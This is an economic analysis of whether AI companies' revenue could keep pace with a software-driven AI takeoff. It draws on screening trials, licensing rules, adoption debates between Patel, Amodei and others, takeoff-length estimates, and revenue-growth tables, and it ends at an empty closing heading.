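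*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 105,934 Swedish women. Half had the usual two readings. For the other half, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the data make it unlikely that AI raised the rate by more than 18 percent.

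The trial also cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, 2026). But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so it didn't test AI on its own. The next table shows how close the trial came to the largest cut possible when a radiologist reads every scan.

| Method | Human readings per 100 women |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | 200 |
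| Swedish trial | about 112 |
| One radiologist for every scan | 100 |
| AI clears low-risk scans alone (Norwegian proposal) | about 60 |

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes the study behind the last row, which used 30,724 past Norwegian scans. The method would have missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening found. The law is a serious obstacle to this method because no radiologist would see the scans of at least 40 women in every 100. EU radiation safety rules put every medical X-ray under the clinical responsibility of a doctor or other qualified practitioner, which includes evaluating the result. US federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each scan, so they have no second reading for AI to replace.

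Even the second reading is hard to remove quickly. England launched a trial, EDITH, in November 2026, ten months after the Swedish results were published. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. In one group, two experts read the scans as usual. In a second group, AI reads them after an expert, and in a third, AI reads them before the experts, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). The trial's ISRCTN registry entry says researchers will also compare the costs of these methods. Ireland's health service was still only "exploring" the use of AI in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026).

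Better AI can't shorten these trials much. The Swedish researchers enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, then waited about two years to see which women turned out to have cancers that screening had missed. By the time they published, the AI they had tested was several years old.

Radiologists would probably keep their jobs even if every program adopted the Swedish method. Britain has 29 percent fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, a gap of almost 2,000, and Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* cites a prediction that the shortfall will reach 39 percent by 2029. Hospitals would use the time saved to shorten waiting lists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that EDITH won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. AI companies could still earn money from the work,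 but hospitals would have to pay them on top of their existing wage bills.

### Do rules bend when the gains are large?

Legal and licensing rules sometimes change very quickly. In spring 2020, within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, most US states let doctors licensed elsewhere treat patients by video. In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the startup Doctronic renew routine prescriptions without a doctor, after doctors had checked the first 250 renewals for each class of drug. This is close to the pharmacy task that Anthropic had rated as feasible for a language model but had not seen Claude doing.

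Both examples are narrow, though. The pandemic waivers let licensed doctors work in more places, but they didn't let anyone else do a doctor's work. Utah's program covers one simple task in one small state. Illinois, by contrast, banned AI therapy, and professional associations have good reason to ask for more laws like that.

The EU's postponement shows how long ordinary lawmaking takes even when governments are in a hurry. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. Changing some dates and simplifying some duties took eight months. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Lawmakers also acted because standards and regulators weren't ready, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would respond to much better AI.

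A takeoff might create enough pressure for emergency waivers, particularly if a rival country were pulling ahead or patients were dying on waiting lists. Without such waivers, a rule that requires a person today will probably still require one in six months.

### What firms could hand over now

| Work | Main legal obstacle | Could firms hand it over within months? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, marketing copy, internal reports | Ordinary liability | Yes |
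| Bookkeeping, customer emails | The firm answers for errors | Yes, where errors are cheap |
| Screening job applicants | Discrimination law, and the GDPR in Europe | Mostly, with people to handle objections |
| Legal briefs | A lawyer answers for what goes to court | The drafting, but not the final check |
| Mammograms | Screening rules and radiation law | At most the second reading |
| Therapy in Illinois | Reserved for licensed professionals | No |

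Office support, computing, and business and financial jobs are lightly regulated, though a few, such as some in accounting, need a license. Together they account for a little under a quarter of US wages, about $2.4 trillion a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 figures. If AI did half of this work at a fifth of the wage, it would bring in about $240 billion a year in the United States alone. Businesses worldwide now pay Anthropic and OpenAI about $95 billion, so the two companies' revenue could more than double before licensing and oversight rules became the main limit on it.

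## Would AI that works like a remote employee avoid these delays?

An AI that could do a whole remote job would avoid most of the integration and redesign that slow adoption today, because a firm could give it a login and a manager, like a new employee. The firm would still need a contract, security rules and someone to answer for mistakes. Missing capability causes part of today's delay, as Dwarkesh Patel argues, but it can't explain all of it, because firms with access to the same models adopt them at very different speeds. New companies built around AI could bypass slow incumbents, though new companies have usually taken years to win a large market share.

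### The case that firms are waiting for better AI

In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks people who expect slow adoption how skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy "immediately". Byrnes argues that human-level AI will be able to do the same, however the immigrants manage it. Human-level AI here means AI that can do what ambitious adults do, such as learning new skills and founding and running companies. Byrnes thinks today's language models would fail badly at running a company for years, so the slow spread of chatbots is not evidence against the argument.

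Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Byrnes and adds that AI should be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and learn what other copies of itself had learned there. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a firm could deploy as many copies of a tested model as it wanted. If models were as capable as knowledge workers, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. Patel concludes that firms spend far less because the models aren't capable enough.

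Patel illustrates what is missing with the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and most jobs contain hundreds of such small judgments. People are valuable because they can make these judgments without anyone having to build a training program for each one.

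Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described AI that would act as a drop-in remote worker in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it might arrive before firms had finished the tedious work of integrating weaker models. Firms could then skip the rest of that work, and the economic value of AI might jump.

### Which steps would disappear?

For the insurer with 500 claims handlers, the next table compares hiring one more remote handler with taking on an AI that can do the handler's whole job.

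| Step | New remote employee | Drop-in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Hiring budget | Hiring budget, if the AI fills a vacancy |
| Contract | Standard employment contract | One negotiation with the AI company, covering every copy |
| Access to systems | Standard login for the job | New security rules, because many copies can act at once |
| Connecting software | None | None, if the AI can reliably use a screen and keyboard |
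| Redesigning the work | None | None at first |
| Job cuts | None | None, if the AI fills vacancies |

AI that works like a remote employee can avoid these delays only if it can do the whole job. If it can do only 80 percent, managers have to redesign the work to divide each job between AI and people.

Settling the contract and security rules could still take months, as data-protection approval did at the British hospitals. But a firm that already buys from Anthropic or OpenAI has done much of this work and might be able to take on a drop-in worker through its existing account.

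US employers make more than 60 million hires a year, mostly to replace people who have left, so they have plenty of openings for such an AI. Suppose a fifth of the staff in US office support, computing, and business and financial jobs leave each year, and employers fill every vacancy with AI at a fifth of the wage. After six months AI would be doing a tenth of this work, without anyone having been laid off. These jobs pay about $2.4 trillion a year, so AI companies would be earning an extra $48 billion a year, about half of what businesses worldwide now pay Anthropic and OpenAI.

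### How well does the immigrant comparison hold up?

Even skilled immigrants usually take time to integrate into an economy. IZA World of Labor's *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance* finds that they do better than other immigrants but still face "serious challenges to their economic integration". Immigration raised Israel's population by 12 percent between 1990 and 1994, after the Soviet Union relaxed its limits on leaving, according to the economist Rachel Friedberg. Many of the newcomers were engineers or doctors. The economists Zvi Eckstein and Yoram Weiss found that employers at first paid them nothing extra for the skills they had brought, though the pay for those skills rose over the years.

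AI wouldn't have some of the problems that immigrants to Israel had, such as learning Hebrew. But the Israeli case suggests that firms might take on AI quickly and still give it only junior work until they trust it. AI companies would then earn revenue early, but at prices closer to a junior employee's wage than an expert's.

The law favors AI at first, because AI needs no visa, while an immigrant needs permission to work. Economic Innovation Group's *Exceptional by Design* (2025) notes that even simple US immigration paperwork can take years. But an immigrant with a visa can sign a lease, earn a medical license and own a company, and an AI can do none of these things. Byrnes could answer that immigrants also face barriers and find ways around them, for example by working with a local partner. An AI could likewise work for a person who owns the company and signs its contracts, though that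 person would have to accept responsibility for whatever the AI did.

An employer usually has to pay for an employee's mistakes, but the employee has reasons to be careful, because they can lose their job or license, or go to prison for fraud. A firm can't threaten an AI in this way, and its contract with the AI company usually covers little of the loss from the AI's mistakes.

AI's biggest advantage is in references. A former employer can vouch for one immigrant, but good results from one copy of a model are evidence about every copy. If a bank reports that a model handled a million payments well, thousands of other banks can use that information. But every copy also shares the same flaws, and the reference goes out of date when the AI company releases a new model, which could happen every few weeks during a takeoff.

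It is harder to compare AI with immigration on the number of new workers. If AI costs $16,000 a year for each $80,000 worker it replaces, $1 trillion of AI labor revenue would pay for the work of about 62 million people. The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, counts roughly 25 million immigrants aged 25 to 54 in the United States in 2019, and they had arrived over decades. Even in Israel, where the workforce grew very quickly by historical standards, immigration added only about 3 percent a year to the population. AI needs chips rather than housing and visas, but like immigrants it needs managers who can decide what it should do. A firm that suddenly had twice as many workers would probably run short of useful instructions for them.

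The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the comparison altogether. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen argues that AI isn't simply more labor. It is more as if "some Star Trek technology fell into our backyard", and people would have to work out how to combine it with everything else they do. Cowen expects this to take less time than the forty years electricity took, but notes that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expect. This describes today's AI well but is less convincing for the AI Byrnes has in mind, which could do much of that work itself.

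### What has happened to revenue since Patel's argument?

Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times too low for models as capable as knowledge workers. That overstated the gap even then. At the end of 2025, the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI was about 1/1,700 of the $50 trillion a year in wages that Patel mentioned to Amodei in February 2026. By the end of October 2026, it was about 1/380.

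Patel also predicted that models would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on learning on the job. The two companies' combined run rate is already $131 billion. At October's pace of growth, it would pass $200 billion around April 2027. Amodei had told Patel that AI could bring in trillions without this kind of learning. Revenue is still far below trillions, but it has grown much faster than Patel expected.

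The rise doesn't refute Patel's main argument, because the models also improved, especially at programming, and the low level of revenue doesn't prove it. The two companies' revenue equals about 0.26 percent of the world's wage bill. If AI costs a fifth as much as the workers it replaces, that revenue would pay for about 1.3 percent of the world's paid work. All the combinations in the next table fit that figure.

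| Share of paid work AI can do | Share of that which firms have handed over |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 100% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 13% | 10% |
| 40% | 3% |

Patel's view is close to the first row, and people who blame slow adoption are closer to the last. We can't tell from revenue alone which row is right. Some AI revenue comes from uses that don't replace anyone's work, so the share of work that firms have handed over is smaller than the figure in each row.

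### Different firms, same models

Comparing customers who can buy the same model gives better evidence, because its capability is the same for all of them. Amodei observed that startups adopt Claude Code many months before large food companies do, which is hard to explain by missing capability. Some of the gap may be because startups write more new software, for which agents are particularly useful. But Amodei said that a developer at a large company has no reason to adopt Claude Code later than one at a startup, apart from the company's own procedures.

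Patel's podcast business is evidence for the other side. He has tried for years to automate simple text tasks there and still hires people for them, even though a business that small has few approvals to wait for.

Freelance work is a similar case, because a client can replace a freelancer without reorganizing anything. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied a large online marketplace after ChatGPT's release. Within months, freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI were getting about 2 percent fewer jobs and earning about 5 percent less. Clients reacted quickly, but the effect was small, as one would expect if AI could then do little of the work.

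Use of a capable model can grow quickly when little stands in the way of adopting it, as it did at OpenAI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. They went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Other firms won't match them, because these are the heaviest users at a company that doesn't have to buy its AI from anyone else. Few people at an insurer could get permission to increase their spending sevenfold in three months, however useful the AI was.

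Both explanations therefore seem right, but about different kinds of work. Many large firms could hand over more programming to AI than they have, whereas even customers eager to hand over video editing are still waiting for better AI.

### Why Amodei and Mollick expect some delay

Amodei and Patel both think that nobody has yet built the AI Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel accepts that adopting it would involve a slight slowdown, but they disagree about how large the slowdown would be. Amodei said he sees "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast" among customers, and that even the country of geniuses wouldn't be an infinitely compelling product. He thinks it might be compelling enough for revenue to grow threefold to tenfold a year even after reaching hundreds of billions of dollars. No company of that size has ever grown that fast, but going from $300 billion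 to $3 trillion would still take a year or more.

Wharton professor Ethan Mollick gives a reason why firms might struggle even with very capable AI. His 2025 essay *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* describes research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped how their own companies worked. The teams found many processes that nobody had designed and some people whose work nobody used. An AI that followed the official procedures at such a company would often do the wrong thing.

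New employees face the same problem and solve it by asking colleagues, so Mollick's point is partly about what AI can't yet do. Mollick also suggests that AI may not need to understand the mess. If a company can describe a good result clearly enough, an agent might find its own way to produce it. This should work better for a sales report than for a disputed insurance claim, where the handlers may disagree about what a good result is.

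### The "normal technology" thesis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that organizations set the pace of AI adoption. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other two steps.

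According to the summary in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the essay also makes the bolder claim that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because developers need to learn from real use. If that is right, a takeoff lasting months is impossible, and there is no need to ask whether revenue could keep up with one. Second Thoughts mentions the obvious reply that developers can improve some abilities, such as programming, in the lab, and that these might carry over to other work.

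The events of 2026 support that reply in fields where computers can check the answers. In little more than a year, AI went from winning medals in student mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, and that progress didn't depend on insurers or hospitals adopting the earlier models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than capability will. They criticize people who assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles, and also people who name an obstacle without asking how to reduce it, such as how to speed up the clinical trials that delay new drugs.

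This version of the thesis is easier to defend because it no longer depends on AI progress being slow. It is also harder to test, because the article, which announces a new research organization called STABL, gives no estimate of how long organizational change will take. The claim is consistent with a delay of either two years or twenty, but only a two-year delay is compatible with Amodei's view.

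### Why Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

One reason was AI's skill at mathematics. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because a lab can measure whether a new training method works and doesn't need a theory of why. He also cites signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

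Patel has not changed his mind about adoption. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and still can't work as his video editor. He expects automated AI researchers to fix this by making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The drop-in worker would then arrive suddenly from the labs, rather than improving gradually over years in customers' offices.

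Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones, but they count much of AI research as open-ended. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Patel could reply that a lab needs better models, not publishable papers. Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's, objects that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure, since a model can score well on a bad measure without becoming more useful. Patel answers that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts new text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

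Other researchers who take fast progress seriously expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil gives a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, but his median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The case for a drop-in worker within a few years therefore depends mainly on whether AI can automate AI research.

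### Could new firms replace slow ones?

If a new firm built around AI does the same work more cheaply than an established one, customers can switch to it, and AI spreads even if established firms never change.

In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied startups from the accelerator Y Combinator and other US startups that raised their first venture capital between 2020 and 2024. Startups built around AI had 25 percent fewer employees than other startups of the same age in the same industry. Engineers made up a larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower. Investors valued the two groups about equally, so valuation per employee was about a third higher at the startups built around AI.

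That is a real difference, but a firm that needs three people instead of four is still far from being run by AI agents. Enthusiasm about AI could also have raised valuations, since they partly reflect investors' hopes. The sample ends before coding agents became good enough to do large amounts of programming, so newer firms may be much smaller. Kim and Koning attribute much of the difference to AI that the startups build into their products, more than to AI tools their staff use.

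Even very successful newcomers have usually needed years to win customers:

| Newcomer | Started | Share reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops in the United States | 1995, when Amazon opened | 16% of retail sales in 2024 | 29 years |
| Uber in New York City | 2011 | More rides than yellow taxis in 2017 | 6 years |
| Lemonade, an insurer built around AI | 2016 | About 0.1% of US property and casualty premiums in 2025 | 9 years |

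Uber grew fastest partly because a passenger could try it once and go back to taxis the next day. Insurance is slower. Lemonade needed a license in each state, enough capital to pay claims, and customers willing to leave their existing insurer. If policies last a year, half come up for renewal in any six months. If a tenth of the customers up for renewal switched to insurers built around AI, those insurers would gain 5 percent of the market in six months.

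AI removes one limit on how fast a new firm can grow, because the firm can copy AI workers instead of recruiting people. The startup Anysphere began selling Cursor, a programming tool, in 2023 and passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2025 with about 300 employees. But Anysphere mostly sold a new product to software teams, which didn't have to drop an old supplier first. New firms could therefore add a lot to AI revenue in software and other lightly regulated services during a short takeoff, but they probably wouldn't displace many banks or insurers.

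### AI companies selling finished work

An AI company could also sell the finished work, so the customer wouldn't have to make internal changes. Firms already pay outside companies to run payroll and answer phones. Some AI products are sold this way too. The software company Intercom, for example, charges 99 cents for each customer question its AI agent resolves.

Selling finished work instead of access to a model could raise an AI company's revenue a great deal without any extra adoption. Suppose an insurer pays a contractor $30 to settle a simple claim, and an AI agent can do it with $3 worth of computing. An AI company that sells access to its model might charge $5 per claim. If it settled the claims itself for $20 each, it would bring in four times as much revenue from the same work, at least until a competitor offered to do it for less.

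The AI company would also have to cover losses from badly settled claims, which its usual contracts leave mostly with the customer. In some fields it would need a license, and most US states let only lawyers own law firms. An insurer with 500 claims handlers of its own would save nothing by sending claims elsewhere until some of those handlers left, so finished work should sell fastest to firms that already use contractors.

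Selling finished work can also put an AI company in competition with its own customers. Anthropic sells its models to Cursor but also sells Claude Code, which does much the same job as Cursor. If Anthropic began settling insurance claims, the software companies that use Claude to build tools for insurers would have a good reason to switch to another model.

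## Can revenue grow within the months a software takeoff might last?

Revenue could grow a lot within a few months, but probably not to the trillions of dollars a year that AI able to do most office work might eventually earn. If Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate starts at about $150 billion and grows between threefold and tenfold a year, it will reach about $260 billion to $475 billion in six months. Revenue could exceed those figures because existing customers can receive a better model overnight. It could fall short if customers' budgets are fixed, chips are scarce or AI companies hold back their best models. The takeoff may need little of this new revenue, because it would run on chips already in use.

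### How long might a software takeoff last?

Estimates of a software takeoff's length run from a few months to several years. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* considers a takeoff of "months-years", driven mainly by more efficient use of compute. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software alone can keep progress accelerating.

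How long a software takeoff lasts depends on how much the software improves and how fast. Forethought estimates, with wide uncertainty, that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reached physical limits. In early 2025, better software and more chips together were doubling the effective compute used to train leading models about every three months. A trillionfold gain is 40 doublings, which would take ten years at that pace and one year at ten times that pace. In one of Forethought's scenarios, rapid software progress slows after about a thousandfold gain, which is ten doublings, or three months at the faster pace.

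However, each round of improvement takes time. If training a new leading model takes three months, as Forethought estimates, only two rounds fit into six months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of a round its "generation time" and shows how much it matters whether this time can keep shrinking. Suppose the first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into six months. But if no round can take less than one month, only three will fit.

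Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself improves, and designing a better training process takes months. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI took over from human researchers, continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. The steady rate could still be dangerously fast, since at ten times the human pace AI would make a decade of progress every year.

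In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead updated their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to include the training time needed to apply software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. By November, however, Lifland and five co-authors expected AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. On those forecasts, the two milestones could be less than a year apart.

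The November forecast relies heavily on METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and his co-authors estimated that AI caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given that less than a 4 percent chance. Either AI research sped up very suddenly or one of the two estimates is wrong, so their dates could easily move again.

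### Why it could be slower

Other researchers doubt that huge numbers of AI researchers could speed up progress so much. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of those steps have to wait for others. AI research has the same problem, since the later steps of a training run depend on the earlier ones. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work.

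Better ways of coordinating AI agents would help, and Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. If coordination improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, it won't delay a takeoff. If it improves more slowly, the takeoff could take longer, or progress could settle at a faster but steady rate. Trammell still thinks automating research would probably cause an explosion in technology, but says hardly anyone has studied how well AI research can be divided up.

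Amodei told Patel that he expects a "soft takeoff" along smooth but fairly steep exponential curves. A slower takeoff would give firms more time to adopt AI. If revenue tripled each year, a run rate of $150 billion would reach about $260 billion after six months and about $4 trillion after three years.

### Six months of growth from $150 billion

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate was $131 billion at the end of October 2026. If it kept growing at October's pace, it would reach about $150 billion by the end of the year. The table shows what would happen next at four rates of growth. The last column assumes that all the extra revenue comes from replacing paid work, that AI costs a fifth as much as the workers it replaces, and that the world's wage bill is $50 trillion.

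| Growth per year | Run rate after 6 months | Time to reach $1 trillion | Time to reach $10 trillion | Share of the world's paid work replaced in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (both companies in October 2026) | $240 billion | 2.0 years | 4.4 years | 0.9% |
| 3-fold | $260 billion | 1.7 years | 3.8 years | 1.1% |
| 10-fold | $475 billion | 10 months | 1.8 years | 3.2% |
| 100-fold (Anthropic in early 2026) | $1.5 trillion | 5 months | 11 months | 13.5% |

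Threefold growth is close to the two companies' recent pace. Tenfold growth would match Anthropic's average from 2023 to 2025, but from a much larger base. Anthropic kept up a hundredfold pace for only about three months, when its run rate was below $30 billion. For the two companies to grow that fast now, customers would have to hand over more than an eighth of the world's paid work within half a year.

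Under the same assumptions, AI companies would earn $10 trillion if AI did all of the world's paid work, including physical work. None of these growth rates would raise their revenue to that level within six months.

The companies would also collect much less money during the takeoff than the final run rate suggests. If revenue didn't grow, they would take in $75 billion over six months. With threefold yearly growth they would take in about $100 billion, and with tenfold growth about $141 billion. Even tenfold growth would give them only about $66 billion more to spend before the takeoff ended.

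### The same six months on an S-curve

Revenue can't keep multiplying at a constant rate, because firms eventually run out of work to hand over. The usual S-curve allows for this by having the ratio of adopted to unadopted work grow by the same factor every year. Going from 10 to 90 percent adoption raises this ratio from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. If that takes one year, the ratio grows 9-fold (the square root of 81) in the first half year, which brings adoption from 10 to 50 percent. If it takes five years, the ratio grows only 1.55-fold in the first half year, and adoption reaches 15 percent.

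| Time to climb from 10% to 90% | After 6 months, starting from 10% | After 6 months, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 37 years (electric motors in US factories, at their 1909–1929 pace) | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 years | 15% | 1.5% |
| 2 years | 25% | 2.9% |
| 1 year | 50% | 8.3% |

The right-hand column may fit a takeoff better. If firms have handed over a tenth of the work AI can do and a takeoff makes AI capable of ten times as much, that share falls to 1 percent. Even if the climb then takes only one year, firms will have handed over only 8.3 percent after six months. Revenue would still be about eight times higher if prices stayed the same, because AI was doing so little of the work at the start.

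An S-curve that starts with threefold growth a year takes about four years to climb, and one that starts with tenfold growth takes about two. Some of the recent growth came from better models, so diffusion alone may be slower.

### What could make revenue grow faster

Existing customers have already approved the AI company and connected their systems, so when a better model comes out they may only have to change a setting. Firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it nine months later.

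A better model can also take over more work without anyone redesigning the process. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example has its agents settle 100,000 simple claims a month at $5 each and has told them to pass anything harder to a person, which they do with 20,000 claims a month. An improved model can settle half of those, and the AI company charges $25 for each because they take more computing. The insurer's monthly bill rises from $500,000 to $750,000, although its instructions haven't changed. A careful insurer would test the new model first, which might take days or weeks, and would still need staff to check a sample of the harder claims.

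More capable AI could also do much of the integration for new customers. If it cut an 18-month project to about four months, as in the earlier example, some firms that began integrating AI after a takeoff started could be paying for it at scale before the takeoff ended.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was doing everything it could to grow 20-fold or 30-fold a year instead of tenfold. At 30-fold a year, $150 billion would become about $820 billion in six months. But Anthropic's growth has slowed sharply since he said this, even though its customers could easily upgrade to each new model. Easy upgrades therefore don't guarantee fast growth. The new model also has to be able to do work that the old one couldn't.

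### What could hold revenue back

Many large firms set their budgets once a year. If a firm sets its budget in January and a takeoff lasts from February to July, the takeoff will be over before the firm makes its next budget. Managers can move money between uses, for example by leaving vacancies unfilled, but a very large increase in AI spending usually needs approval from senior leadership. Suppose the customers that provide half of the $150 billion can't increase their spending for six months, while the rest triple theirs. The run rate would double to $300 billion instead of tripling to $450 billion.

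Contracts can cause similar delays. Customers that pay a fixed price per employee won't pay more for heavier use until they renew. A firm that has promised a call center two years of work saves little by giving that work to AI before the contract ends. If the end dates of these two-year contracts are evenly spread, only a quarter of them will end in any six-month period.

AI companies could also run short of chips. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for research and half for serving customers. The half that serves customers brings in $150 billion. If the company stopped its research and used all its chips to serve customers, it could earn $300 billion at the same prices. To earn more than that without new chips, it would need to raise prices or get more work out of each chip. A software takeoff would increase the work each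 chip can do, which could greatly raise this limit. It would also make research more valuable, so the company might use a smaller share of its chips to serve customers.

### When AI companies hold models back

An AI company can't earn anything from a model it doesn't release. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company wanted to improve security and alignment before pretraining, and no incident had prompted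 the delay.

Pausing releases costs Anthropic sales right away, whereas delaying pretraining costs it sales only when the next model comes out late. The 14-day wait applies to Anthropic's own research, so the company could still sell a model to customers during those two weeks. The wait would slow AI progress without slowing adoption, giving revenue more time to catch up.

Two analyses estimate how much time such waits would add. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days for each improved model would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using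 the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. If the revenue run rate were tripling every year, four more months would raise it by almost half. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, which had just failed to predict the November speed-up, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

Anthropic has said it is willing to lose money in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up. Competition also discourages such sacrifices, since customers may switch to a rival that releases its best model.

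Governments can withhold models too. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Anthropic's run rate still rose from $47 billion in late May to $65 billion at the end of July, so a short ban doesn't necessarily stop growth. A ban that lasted for most of a six-month takeoff would reduce revenue much more, because customers would be buying models far behind the best ones.

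### Amodei's estimate of the lag

In the February 2026 interview, Amodei guessed that a "country of geniuses in a data center" could exist within one or two years and that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one or two years later, though he allowed that this lag could be as long as five years. In his slow scenario, the AI arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions in 2030.

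Amodei expects such AI to increase revenue threefold to tenfold a year, so the lag would be one or two years if revenue had to rise from $300 billion to $3 trillion. A five-year lag would mean growth of only 58 percent a year. That is much slower than today's growth, even though the AI would be far better, so Amodei has good reason to doubt it. A lag that long would be more likely if AI companies faced strict regulation or had to cut their prices a lot.

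Amodei used medicine to explain why revenue might take time to arrive. An AI might find many new drugs quickly, but companies would still have to test them, get them approved and manufacture them. Even in the pandemic, he said, getting the vaccine to everyone took a year and a half. Patel objected that a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for slow customers such as banks and drug companies, because it could start its own companies or do AI research. Drug trials would still take time, as Patel accepted, but AI research could proceed without any customers.

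Nobody has sold AI this capable, so Amodei's estimate is an educated guess based on how Anthropic's customers have behaved so far. He also offered it to explain why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute, which gave him a reason to stress the uncertainty. But even his shortest lag is twice as long as a six-month takeoff. If he is right, most of the trillions will arrive after AI has gone far beyond human ability.

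### Does a software takeoff need new revenue?

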